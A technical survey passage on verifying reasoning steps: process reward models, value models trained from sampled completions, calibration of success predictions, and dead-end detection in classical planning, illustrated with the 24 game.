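A reasoning model that is simply told to check each step is an unreliable verifier. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words of the instructions could move F1 by three or four points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others kept looping until they reached the length limit. Khalifa and colleagues therefore had a model write many critiques of solutions from Lightman and colleagues' data. They trained their verifier, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 critiques that were short enough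 and whose verdicts matched the human labels.

In one example, ThinkPRM checks a solution to a problem about a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. It recomputes the block's surface area as 40, tests the claim that the cut leaves this area unchanged, and works out that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones.

The 1,000 critiques contain about 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than a classifier built on the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels. The reasoning model presumably had much of the skill already, and the training taught it to finish and to give a usable verdict. The filter compared only the verdicts, so a critique that reached the right verdict by bad reasoning could still pass.

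The model in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes an analysis and a short Python program for each step, runs the program, and reads the output before judging the step. Averaging eight critiques raised the 7-billion-parameter version's F1 from 75.2 to 80.5. Most of the benefit comes from the written analysis. The same model still scored 79.3 with the code switched off, while a version trained on the same data to give verdicts directly, without analysis or code, scored 60.0.

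GenPRM's step labels reflect both whether a step looks right and whether it greatly reduces the solver's chances of success. Zhao and colleagues first labelled a step as good if sampled completions succeeded at least 80% as often after it as before it. They then discarded every solution on which a judging model disagreed with any of these labels, which removed about half of all solutions.

### Learning which step failed from the answer alone

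Jia, Fang and colleagues train a PRM without step labels. They assume that a solution succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct, so a failed solution must contain a wrong step. The model gives each prefix an error probability, combines these into one prediction for the whole solution, and learns by comparing that prediction with whether the final answer was wrong.

An early experiment combined the prefix probabilities in the obvious way, by taking the largest p, and failed. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model learned to judge only that one and gave nearly every earlier prefix a probability close to zero, which turned it into an outcome model.

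Their remedy is a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more:

prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ e^(pⱼ/α)

For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.54 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Every prefix keeps some weight, so training pushes the model to score all of them.

They prove that for a small enough α, the true step labels are the only ones that minimise the expected loss. This works because a correct prefix also appears in successful solutions, which push its error probability down to zero. The theorem therefore assumes that no correct prefix appears in failed solutions overwhelmingly more often than in successful ones.

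This assumption fails in tasks like the 24 game, where the method cannot distinguish an incorrect step from a correct one that leads to a dead end. The step 4 + 9 = 13 from the earlier example is correct, but no successful solution begins with it. Nothing in the training data would lower its error probability, so the model could learn to label a valid sum as an error.

In mathematics, where the assumption is more plausible, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench with a 7-billion-parameter model. The next-best method trained on outcomes scored 38.1 but did better on the two hardest collections. With a 3-billion-parameter model the lead was larger, 37.6 against 30.9.

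In another experiment, they reduced Lightman and colleagues' labels to one per solution, recording only whether the solution contained an error. A different model trained on these labels reached 64.3, close to its score when trained on the full step labels. One label per solution can thus work nearly as well as step labels if it describes the reasoning rather than the answer, but people still had to read the steps to produce those labels.

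### Current scores

These F1 scores are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench:

| Model | How it judges | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | general reasoning model with instructions | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B | general reasoning model with instructions | 83.7 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion parameters | eight critiques with code | 82.6 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion | eight critiques with code | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | classifier, sampled labels filtered by a judge | 78.3 |
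| GPT-4o | general model with instructions | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | classifier, human labels | 56.5 |
| Weakest-link method, 7 billion | classifier, outcomes only | 40.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | classifier, sampled labels | 31.5 |

The general models here date from 2024 and early 2025, so a score of at least 87.9 is possible now. Among small classifiers, direct step supervision still makes a large difference. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on the MATH part of the test, but the older model was still the best overall in that comparison, which the paper attributes to the large amount of step supervision that model received.

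### Judging the actions of agents

An agent that uses software tools also works in steps, and each step is a command. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 984 such steps. Each case includes the history so far, a correct command and a plausible wrong one. The model being tested must pick the correct command, so guessing gives 50%.

In one case, a user asks an agent to copy some files into a folder. The wrong action calls the copy command with full file paths. This matches the user's request, but the tool copies only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. To see the problem, a judge needs to know the tool's rules and the current state of the file system.

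PRMs for mathematics and web browsing scored between 49% and 53%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 reached 74.4% and Claude-4.5-haiku 75.1%. Li and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters for the purpose, and it scored highest, at 78.6%. Its lead depends entirely on one of the four source collections, where it scored 86.4% and the large commercial models scored below 50%. On the other three, GPT-5 was better. Li and colleagues also used several models to choose among eight attempts at a task. Models with high test scores helped the agent most, and those that scored below 50% often made it perform worse than it did alone.

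"Correct" also has a looser meaning here than in arithmetic. The actions labeled correct come from reference solutions or from a language model's corrections, and other actions might work too. Li and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the chosen action was strictly better than the rejected one, which is a judgment of preference as much as validity.

The same looseness appears in *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for systems that search for documents before answering. Its labels agreed well with a frontier model's on final answers, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. The judges had to decide whether such a step added "new useful information", and they apparently applied that criterion differently.

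### Correct steps into a dead end

Even a PRM that judged step correctness perfectly would mark 4 + 9 = 13 as correct in the 24 game, although the move can leave 10, 13 and 13, from which 24 can't be reached. It would also mark all ten valid moves from that dead end as correct. Using this PRM would keep a program from making arithmetic errors but wouldn't help it choose between valid moves.

More training could not fix this, because the correctness of the steps so far does not determine whether the target is still reachable. The sum 4 + 9 = 13 is correct whether the target is 24 or 36, but the resulting state 10, 13, 13 is feasible for 36 (10 + 13 + 13 = 36) and not for 24. Even a perfect PRM can therefore verify the steps already taken without detecting that they lead to a dead end.

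Labelling instructions sometimes judge a step by whether the solution can still be reached after it. Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake includes any step after which the solver could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". Under this rule, 4 + 9 = 13 is a mistake because it leads to a dead end, even though the arithmetic is correct. Lightman and colleagues' neutral label fits the same step, since it covers poor suggestions that are technically valid. The *VersaPRM* instructions accept a step in the wrong direction if the approach is logical, so under them the step could count as good. Three PRMs trained on these labels could therefore give the same valid step three different scores, and only the one trained on Uesato and colleagues' labels would have to learn anything like dead-end detection. Their annotators could identify dead ends because the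 problems were easy and the annotators had a reference solution, but for a hard search problem, nobody may know whether a state is a dead end.

Lightman and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. Early in their project, labellers chose among several next steps, and the solution continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. The researchers switched to labelling complete solutions that the model had written.

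The best reply to this objection is that a PRM doesn't need to detect dead ends if correct work rarely leads to one. Suppose 40 of 100 possible next steps contain errors, and only three of the 60 valid ones lead to dead ends. A perfect PRM would discard the 40 errors, lowering the share of useless steps from 43% to 5%. But if 45 of the 60 valid steps led to dead ends, 75% of the steps it kept would be useless.

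School mathematics is close to the first case, because a true statement about the problem doesn't usually stop the solver from finding the answer. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome model only on whether final answers were right, but it agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Correct steps and correct answers are so closely linked in those problems that the model partly learned to predict one by learning to predict the other. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

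The assumption that a correct step leaves the problem solvable is least likely to hold when a valid step uses up something the solver needs later, as in the 24 game and Sokoban. An agent can also run a valid command that deletes the only copy of a file it needs later.

Much of the evidence for PRMs comes from ranking finished solutions, where dead ends no longer matter. Results for unfinished solutions are mixed, even in mathematics. ThinkPRM outperformed other verifiers when it guided a beam search on MATH problems. But in early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, using a reward model to choose after every step, instead of once at the end, raised final-answer error by one to two percentage points.

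## Value models that predict success from sampled completions

To train a value model, which predicts a policy's chance of success, developers need only a policy that can complete partial solutions and an automatic check on final answers. No one has to judge individual steps, so developers can produce millions of labels for problems whose answers they already know.

### From completions to labels

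The developer first samples complete solutions to many problems and cuts each one off at several points. A policy generates n completions, or rollouts, from each of these prefixes. If K of them pass the answer check, the prefix's label is K/n. The developer then trains a model to predict the label from the problem and the prefix, usually using the cross-entropy loss given earlier for step labels, with K/n in place of y.

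These labels are noisy. If a prefix has true value p, its label typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.18 for p = 0.5 and n = 8. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. The noise does less damage than this suggests, because it averages out over many prefixes. If the model predicts r, its expected squared error against the label is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term doesn't depend on r, so the best prediction is still p. Predicting p also minimizes expected cross-entropy. Even one completion per prefix would be enough, given enough prefixes.

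A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between covering more solutions and drawing more completions from each prefix. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tried different splits. Covering more solutions worked better when the budget was small, and drawing more completions to reduce noise worked better when it was large.

### Math-Shepherd's hard and soft labels

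Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built Math-Shepherd, an early value model that later papers often use as a baseline. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight completions from every step, and used these completions to label the steps of about 440,000 solutions.

A step's soft label is K/n, the fraction of its n sampled completions that succeed. Its hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. If one of eight completions succeeds, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1.

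The two labels estimate different quantities. Soft labels average out to p, while a hard label equals 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A prefix gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of n independent completions succeeds. With eight completions, a prefix with value 0.1 gets a 1 57% of the time, and a prefix with value 0.5 almost always does. A model trained on these labels therefore predicts the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which can be much higher than the chance that a single attempt does. As n grows, the label comes to show only whether the policy can succeed at all, because every prefix with a positive value eventually gets a 1.

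Wang, Li and colleagues compared their labels with their own judgments of 160 steps. Hard labels from four completions agreed with those judgments on 86% of steps, but agreement fell when they drew more completions. This is probably because a single correct completion sets a step's label to 1. If the solver recovers from a wrong step once in 20 attempts, that step will be labeled 1 once enough completions are drawn. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human judgments as the number of completions grew. Verifiers trained on the two kinds of label still performed about equally well, and Math-Shepherd uses hard labels because they fit ordinary language-model training.

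In the main test, the verifier chose one of 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. When a 67-billion-parameter model generated the solutions, the verifier chose a correct one for 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome model and 45.4% for majority voting, which returns the most common answer.

Math-Shepherd's F1 of 31.5 on ProcessBench is low compared with these results, but its labels indicate whether a solver could still succeed after a step, not whether the step was wrong.

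### The same state has a different value for each player

The 24 game shows how strongly value depends on the policy. Suppose a player picks two of the remaining numbers at random and replaces them with one of six results, also chosen at random: the sum, the product, either difference or either quotient. From 4, 4, 10, three pairs give 18 equally likely moves. In two of them, the player subtracts one of the 4s from 10, leaving 4 and 6. The other 16 lead to dead ends. Only one of the six results from 4 and 6 is 24, so the random player wins from 4, 4, 10 with probability 2/18 × 1/6 = 1/54. From 6, 9, 13, the only first move that works is 13 − 9, so the probability is 1/18 × 1/6 = 1/108.

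A slightly better player also moves at random, but makes 24 whenever it can do so in one move. A perfect player never moves from a feasible state into a dead end.

| State | Random player | Random until the last move | Perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 10 | 1/54 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 6, 9, 13 | 1/108 | 1/18 | 1 |
| 10, 13, 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the values in the first two rows are correct. A model trained on the random player's games should score 4, 4, 10 twice as high as 6, 9, 13. That preference is useless to the perfect player.

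The policy can also change after the value model has been trained. Wang, Li and colleagues improved a 7-billion-parameter solver by reinforcement learning but kept the old verifier. Choosing answers by the verifier's score was more accurate on MATH than majority voting before this training (37.3% against 35.1%), but less accurate afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). They suggest that the verifier was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger solver.

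### What a run of failures proves

If the random player makes eight attempts from 4, 4, 10, the chance that all of them fail is (53/54)⁸, or 86%. With sixteen attempts, it is 74%. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 161 attempts from 4, 4, 10 and 323 from 6, 9, 13. With the eight completions per step that Math-Shepherd used, most labels for 4, 4, 10 would be 0, the same label that the dead end 10, 13, 13 always gets.

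A run of failures limits how high the value can plausibly be. If the value were above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), n failures in a row would have a probability below 5%. This limit is 31% after 8 failures, 17% after 16, and 1.8% after 161. It never reaches 0, so failures alone can't prove that a state is a dead end.

Failures are weak evidence even when the alternatives are clear. Suppose a program knows that a state is either a dead end or worth 1/54 to the random player, with equal probability. After eight failures, the probability of a dead end is

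0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.86) = 0.54

The eight attempts have moved it from 50% to 54%. After 161 failures it would be about 95%.

A trained value model can estimate a state's chance of success better than the raw count of successful completions from that state, because it also learns from completions sampled from similar states. But if it can't distinguish dead ends from states that are difficult but solvable, it will give them all the same low score, their average value.

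### Labels from a single completion

The labels that take the least compute require no extra completions. Yu, Gao and Wang (2024) train their outcome-supervised value model on finished solutions, copying each solution's outcome, right or wrong, to all of its prefixes. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) used the same idea to train their token-by-token verifier.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, compared these copied outcomes with Math-Shepherd's hard and soft labels as training data for part of their own verifier. When choosing among 512 solutions to each MATH problem, the verifier reached 61.1% accuracy with copied outcomes, 62.8% with hard labels and 63.4% with soft labels. Hard and soft labels required eight completions from every step, so copying outcomes lowered accuracy by about two percentage points but avoided a large amount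 of sampling.

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, often without clear steps, so the compute needed to sample completions becomes a bigger problem. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 14 solutions per problem from four DeepSeek models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then wrote one completion from each of four random points in each solution. This gave 56 completions per problem and, after filtering, about 2.5 million in total.

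Every position in a completion gets the completion's final outcome as its label, because the text that follows it is also a sample from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Positions before the cut get no label, because another model may have written the text that follows them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues discarded the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 completions failed. Some of these were ambiguous or unanswerable, but others were too hard for the small model. The value model was therefore not trained on any problem that the small model always failed, which may make its predictions too high on very hard ones.

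Their search extends partial solutions in blocks of 4,096 tokens. It draws two continuations of each, keeps the half with the highest predicted value, and goes on until all the solutions have finished. The solutions then vote on the answer, with their predicted values as weights. These are average accuracies on four sets of problems from American school competitions, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the solver:

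| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 19.4% |
| Majority vote of 256 attempts | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by value, no search | 43.2% |
| Search guided by Math-Shepherd | 41.6% |
| Search guided by the new value model | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from sampling and voting. Weighting the votes by value adds 3.5 points, and using the value model during the search adds another 2.5. In a separate test, Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same search but picked the blocks at random. Accuracy was lower at every budget, so the value model's scores for unfinished solutions did help.

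The same value model also guided larger solvers. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, the search beat majority voting 56.4% to 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter solver, it led by only 61.0% to 59.6%, and majority voting won by seven points on one of the four competitions. The budgets also differed between the two solvers, so solver size may not be the only cause of the smaller lead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning is too unlike the value model's training data, and they recommend training new value models for stronger solvers.

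### Rewarding progress

A state can have a high value because of the latest step or because of earlier ones. Setlur and colleagues argue that a step should get credit for its progress, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. Reinforcement learning calls this the advantage. If step a leads from state s to state s′, its progress under a policy μ is

A(s, a) = V(s′, μ) − V(s, μ)

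For the random player at 4, 4, 10, computing 10 − 4 raises the value from 1/54 to 1/6, so its progress is 8/54. Each of the 16 bad moves has progress −1/54. Weighted by how often the player makes each move, progress averages to zero. This is always true of progress under a player's own policy, because the value of a state is the weighted average of the values after each move the player might make.

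In one of the paper's examples, a beam search keeps two states. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a strong state, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker state. A search that ranks states by value keeps the result of the first step and discards the result of the second.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. If the values were exact and the policy had to finish alone from the chosen state, the program should take the state with the higher value. Measuring progress becomes useful when many steps remain and the beam would otherwise fill up with continuations of one state. Setlur and colleagues therefore don't replace the value with progress but add the two. If π is the solver, a step's score is

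V(s′, π) + α × A(s, a)

where α sets the weight of progress. They measure progress under a second policy μ, which they call the prover. In reinforcement learning, progress measured under the solver itself would produce the same updates as rewarding outcomes alone.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails from almost every state, and a very strong one succeeds from almost every state, so in both cases progress is close to zero. A convenient family of provers makes K attempts with the solver and keeps the best. If the solver succeeds with probability p and the program can recognise a right answer, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, the same formula as for the hard labels. Take two states with solver values of 0.1 and 0.3:

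| Prover | First state | Second state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Experiments support this. When a 2-billion-parameter solver ran a beam search on MATH, the best-of-4 prover gave better results than best-of-2 or best-of-32. A prover can also be weaker than the solver. For a 27-billion-parameter solver, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the solver as its own prover.

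The argument against strong provers assumes that they can recover from any step, but no player can recover from a dead end in the 24 game. The perfect player's value drops from 1 to 0 when a move leads from a feasible state into a dead end, and doesn't change otherwise. Its progress would therefore identify every such mistake, but a program that had the perfect player wouldn't need to search.

Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the solver. The bound rises when the prover's progress varies more between the solver's possible steps, and falls when the prover and the solver disagree strongly about which steps are good. It assumes exact values and a small learning rate. Under these idealised assumptions, replacing progress with value wouldn't change the update, so the theorem supports using a separate prover but not preferring progress to value.

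The evidence for using progress is therefore experimental. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome model, and used 1.5 to 5 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. It also did better than beam search using only the solver's value. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward improved accuracy by more than 6% and made training five to six times as sample-efficient.

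### Prefix gain

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, also measure a difference in values, but their baseline is solving the problem from scratch. The gain of a prefix is the solver's success rate when it continues from the prefix, minus its success rate from scratch. A prefix with a value of 0.7 has a gain of 0.6 on a problem that the solver usually fails (0.1 from scratch) and −0.2 on one that it usually solves (0.9 from scratch).

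They measured gain with six small models, called students, by sampling eight completions per prefix from each. They put the students' gains on a common scale and averaged them. They then built 280,000 pairs of prefixes from 20,000 solutions, pairing only prefixes from the same problem, and trained a model to predict which prefix in each pair had the higher average gain.

Training on such pairs removes the baseline that distinguishes gain from value. Both prefixes belong to the same problem, so each student's success rate from scratch is the same for both and cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other. This leaves a comparison of values averaged over six policies. Any advantage over an ordinary value model must therefore come from the averaging, the training on comparisons or the choice of data, not from subtracting the baseline.

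The students' results also show that a prefix's value depends on the policy completing it. All six students showed similar trends when averaged over many prefixes, but they agreed only moderately on individual prefixes, and students of similar ability agreed more. Giving the weaker students more weight produced a model that worked better with a weak solver, and giving the stronger students more weight did the same for a strong solver.

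Zhou and colleagues tested their model in beam search, where N is the number of continuations sampled at each stage. These are accuracies on 500 MATH problems:

| Solver | Scoring model | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rollout-labelled PRM | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| | Value-style model (PQM) | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| | Conditional reward model (CRM) | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
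| | Prefix gain | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Rollout-labelled PRM | 66.4% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 69.2% |
| | Value-style model (PQM) | 65.6% | 66.0% | 68.2% | 66.0% |
| | Conditional reward model (CRM) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 73.8% | 74.6% |
| | Prefix gain | 71.8% | 71.8% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The "PRM" in the first row of each group was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, so it is a value model in the sense used here, although the search takes the lowest of its step scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved 43.2% of the problems at N = 4 continuations but only 23.0% at N = 100, while the prefix-gain model kept improving as N increased.

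The PRM and the conditional reward model, which links partial solutions to final outcomes, both learned from Math-Shepherd's data, so they differ from the prefix-gain model in training data as well as method. The value-style model is a closer comparison because it learned from the same set of solutions as the prefix-gain model. It was still 20.6 points behind with Llama-3.1-8B at N = 100.

The new labels also took less computation to produce, by a factor of 18.5 according to Zhou and colleagues. They drew 6.7 million completions from student models averaging 2 billion parameters, and estimate that Math-Shepherd needed about 35.6 million from a 7-billion-parameter model.

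### Early steps and late steps

Chen and colleagues compared a step judge and a value model on PRMBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning, and plotted accuracy against step position. The value model was weak on early steps, where the step judge was more accurate. The step judge weakened later in the solution, and the value model overtook it towards the end.

The value model is weak at the start because a solver can often still recover from a mistake after one or two steps, so good and bad prefixes have similar values. For the students in Zhou and colleagues' study, prefixes of wrong solutions likewise had a gain near zero at first, which fell sharply only later. The early weakness is also partly due to training, since PRMBench tests error detection and the value model was trained to predict success. Near the end, little can change, so the value is close to the outcome. The step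 judge may have weakened because it had trouble keeping track of a long argument, but this explanation is less certain.

Their own model, BiRM, makes both predictions, and learns correctness from a large language model's labels. The search ranks states by

correctness + β × value

where β is a weight. The idea comes from A*, a classic search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. In A* both terms are costs in the same unit, so their sum estimates the total cost of a route. Adding two probabilities gives a score that can rank states but has no such meaning.

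BiRM was more accurate than either prediction alone at every stage on PRMBench. In beam search on MATH with a sample size of 100, it solved 46.1% of the problems with a Llama model, compared with 42.3% for a step judge and 41.1% for an outcome model. With a stronger Qwen model, BiRM solved 62.5%, the step judge 60.7% and the outcome model 60.1%.

### Are the predicted probabilities right?

A value model is calibrated if, for example, the policy succeeds from about 80% of the prefixes that the model scores at 0.8. Deciding how many attempts to make, or when to give up, requires calibration, but ranking states doesn't, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged.

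*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of existing PRMs with the success rates of six language models, estimated from eight completions per prefix. The scores were usually too high, especially for weak language models and hard problems.

Some of this excess comes from training. Hard labels overstate the chance of success in a single attempt. The main PRM in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, learned from labels that a judging model had filtered for step correctness, so its training didn't tie its scores to any particular solver's success rate. A PRM also gives a prefix the same score whether a weak or a strong model has to finish it, because its input doesn't identify the solver.

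To correct the scores, Park and colleagues collected completions from each solver on 500 training problems and fine-tuned the PRM on the results. The new version predicts quantiles of the success rate instead of a single number. For the quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is one that the true rate exceeds about 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, the best prediction is the median.

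One measure of calibration sorts the predictions into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and success rate. Park and colleagues used the median predictions for this, on MATH and on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025:

| Solver | Problems | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.236 | 0.004 |
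| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The third row is weak evidence of a good value model, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in one attempt and a model that always predicted failure would be almost perfectly calibrated. In 11 of the 12 combinations of solver and test, the error after correction was between about 0.07 and 0.15. Errors of this size could easily hide the difference in value between 4, 4, 10 and a dead end, which is less than 0.02 for the random player.

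Park and colleagues used the corrected predictions to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For p = 1/54 and C = 0.95, this gives the 161 attempts mentioned above. If a model overestimates p as 0.2, the formula gives 14, and the real chance of a success in 14 attempts is only 23%.

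The same problem appeared in the experiments. With a target of 99% and a limit of 64 attempts, the uncorrected scores were so high that the program made only about one attempt per problem. Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.7% of the MATH problems this way and 64.4% when it always made 64 attempts. With the corrected 10% quantile, it averaged about 23 attempts per problem and solved 62.2%.

On AIME, the corrected program used more than 90% of its budget with every solver, because the formula gives a larger number of attempts as p gets smaller and no finite number when p is 0. A program that follows it makes the most attempts on the states that are most likely to be dead ends. Park and colleagues note that a program could instead give up, or hand the problem to a stronger model, when the predicted value is very low.

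### Predicting how reliable a score is

A score of 0.5 can reflect good evidence for a 50% success rate or uncertainty about the rate. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a value model, BetaPRM, that distinguishes these cases. For each prefix, it predicts a Beta distribution over possible success rates between 0 and 1. It outputs the distribution's mean, μ, which serves as the usual score, and a second parameter, κ, which controls how tightly the distribution clusters around the mean.

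The model learns from the count K instead of the ratio K/n. Training raises the probability of the observed count under the predicted distribution. For example, with 16 completions, a prediction that all success rates are equally likely gives each count from 0 to 16 a probability of about 6%. A prediction that the rate is exactly 0.5 gives eight successes a probability of 20%, but gives zero successes only about one in 65,000. Training therefore favors confident predictions that fit the observed count and heavily penalizes those that don't.

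Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images, using 16 completions per prefix. In choosing among 16 solutions, BetaPRM beat a value model trained on the ratios by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. The two were about equally good at finding wrong steps. BetaPRM's selection rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain reflects both the new rule and the new training.

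They then used the uncertainty to save computation. The program samples solutions in batches and stops when the pessimistic estimate for the leading solution is above the optimistic estimates for all the others. Otherwise, it returns to a doubtful step in the most promising rival and samples new continuations from there. This used 17–34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose slightly on all four benchmarks. Accuracy was lower in every comparison when the uncertainty was instead estimated roughly from an ordinary value model's score alone. The paper shows that decisions using κ turn out better but gives no calibration errors, so the evidence that κ measures reliability is indirect.

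After 16 failures, BetaPRM can predict that the success rate is probably tiny and indicate that this prediction is reliable. It cannot predict a dead end, where the success rate is exactly 0, because a Beta distribution puts all its probability on rates above 0.

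## Dead-end detection in classical planning

A classical planner can sometimes prove that a state is a dead end, rather than infer it from failed completions, because it has an exact description of every possible action and can use that description to reason about all continuations at once.

### Planning tasks

A planning task consists of a set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A fact is a statement such as "the truck is at A", and a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Unlike the text of a partial solution, a state does not record how its facts became true.

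Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must be true before the action, additions add(a), which it makes true, and deletions del(a), which it makes false. Driving from A to B on a tank with two units of fuel has the preconditions "truck at A" and "two units". It adds "truck at B" and "one unit", and deletes both preconditions. In general, an action turns state s into

(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

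The goal is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to a state containing all the goal facts. A state is a dead end if no plan starts from it.

### Why an easier task gives a safe detector

A relaxation is an easier version of a task in which every plan for the original still works. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original, so a detector that outputs "dead end" only in that case is safe. It can still miss dead ends, because the relaxation may have a solution when the original does not.

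The most common relaxation ignores deletions. A truck that drives from A to B is then in both places and still has all its fuel. Since facts only accumulate, a program can apply every available action until nothing new becomes true, then check whether the goal is true. *The FF Planning System* proves that a planner can find a relaxed plan in polynomial time whenever one exists. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, but a detector only needs to check whether there is one.

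Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, examined how often this relaxation misses dead ends. He sorted 30 standard planning domains, each a family of similar tasks, into four classes:

| Class | Dead ends | Domains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | None, because every move has a reverse move | 10 | Towers of Hanoi |
| Harmless | None, although some moves are irreversible | 10 | Changing tyres, where no action deflates an inflated tyre |
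| Recognised | Some, and the heuristic detects them all | 4 | A rover takes the only soil sample but has no route to the lander |
| Unrecognised | Some, and the heuristic misses at least one | 6 | Trucks use up too much fuel |

The classification covers only solvable tasks, and each domain gets the worst class that any of its tasks falls into. Two thirds of the domains have no dead ends. In the six unrecognised domains, a search can go arbitrarily deep into a region of dead ends without detecting any of them. At an airport, for instance, two planes that block each other's way can pass through each other in the relaxed task, so the dead end goes undetected.

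A domain's actions alone determine whether it has dead ends, but recognising them depends on the heuristic. A stronger heuristic can therefore move a domain out of the worst class, in which dead ends go unrecognised.

### Critical-path heuristics

Ignoring deletions amounts to checking whether each fact can be achieved on its own. Critical-path heuristics also check whether the facts in certain groups can be achieved at the same time. These groups are called conjunctions, and they form a set C.

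The calculation runs backwards from the goal. Suppose all the facts in a set G have to become true. An action can be the last step towards G if it adds at least one fact in G and deletes none. Before that action, the following facts must be true:

R(G, a) = (G \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

Write A[G] for the actions that can be this last step. Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016), in *Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search*, define the estimated number of steps from state s to G as follows:

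- h(s, G) = 0 if G is already true in s
- h(s, G) = 1 + the minimum of h(s, R(G, a)) over all a in A[G], if G belongs to C
- h(s, G) = the maximum of h(s, G′) over all G′ in C that are part of G, otherwise

The estimate for a conjunction in C is thus one step more than the lowest estimate among the ways of preparing for it, and the estimate for any other set of facts is the highest estimate among its parts. If no action can be the last step in achieving a conjunction, its estimate is infinite. If every route to the goal depends on an unreachable conjunction, the estimate for the goal is also infinite, and s is a dead end.

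The last rule makes this a relaxation. A real plan has to achieve all the parts together, which takes at least as many steps as achieving the hardest one. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true distance, whatever conjunctions C contains. Adding conjunctions to C can reveal more dead ends without mislabeling any solvable state as one.

If the set of conjunctions C contains only single facts, the heuristic finds the same dead ends as one that ignores deletions. If C contains large enough conjunctions, the heuristic finds every dead end. The computation is polynomial in the size of C, but C grows quickly as larger conjunctions are included, so the heuristic is fast with single facts, slow with pairs, and mostly infeasible with triples.

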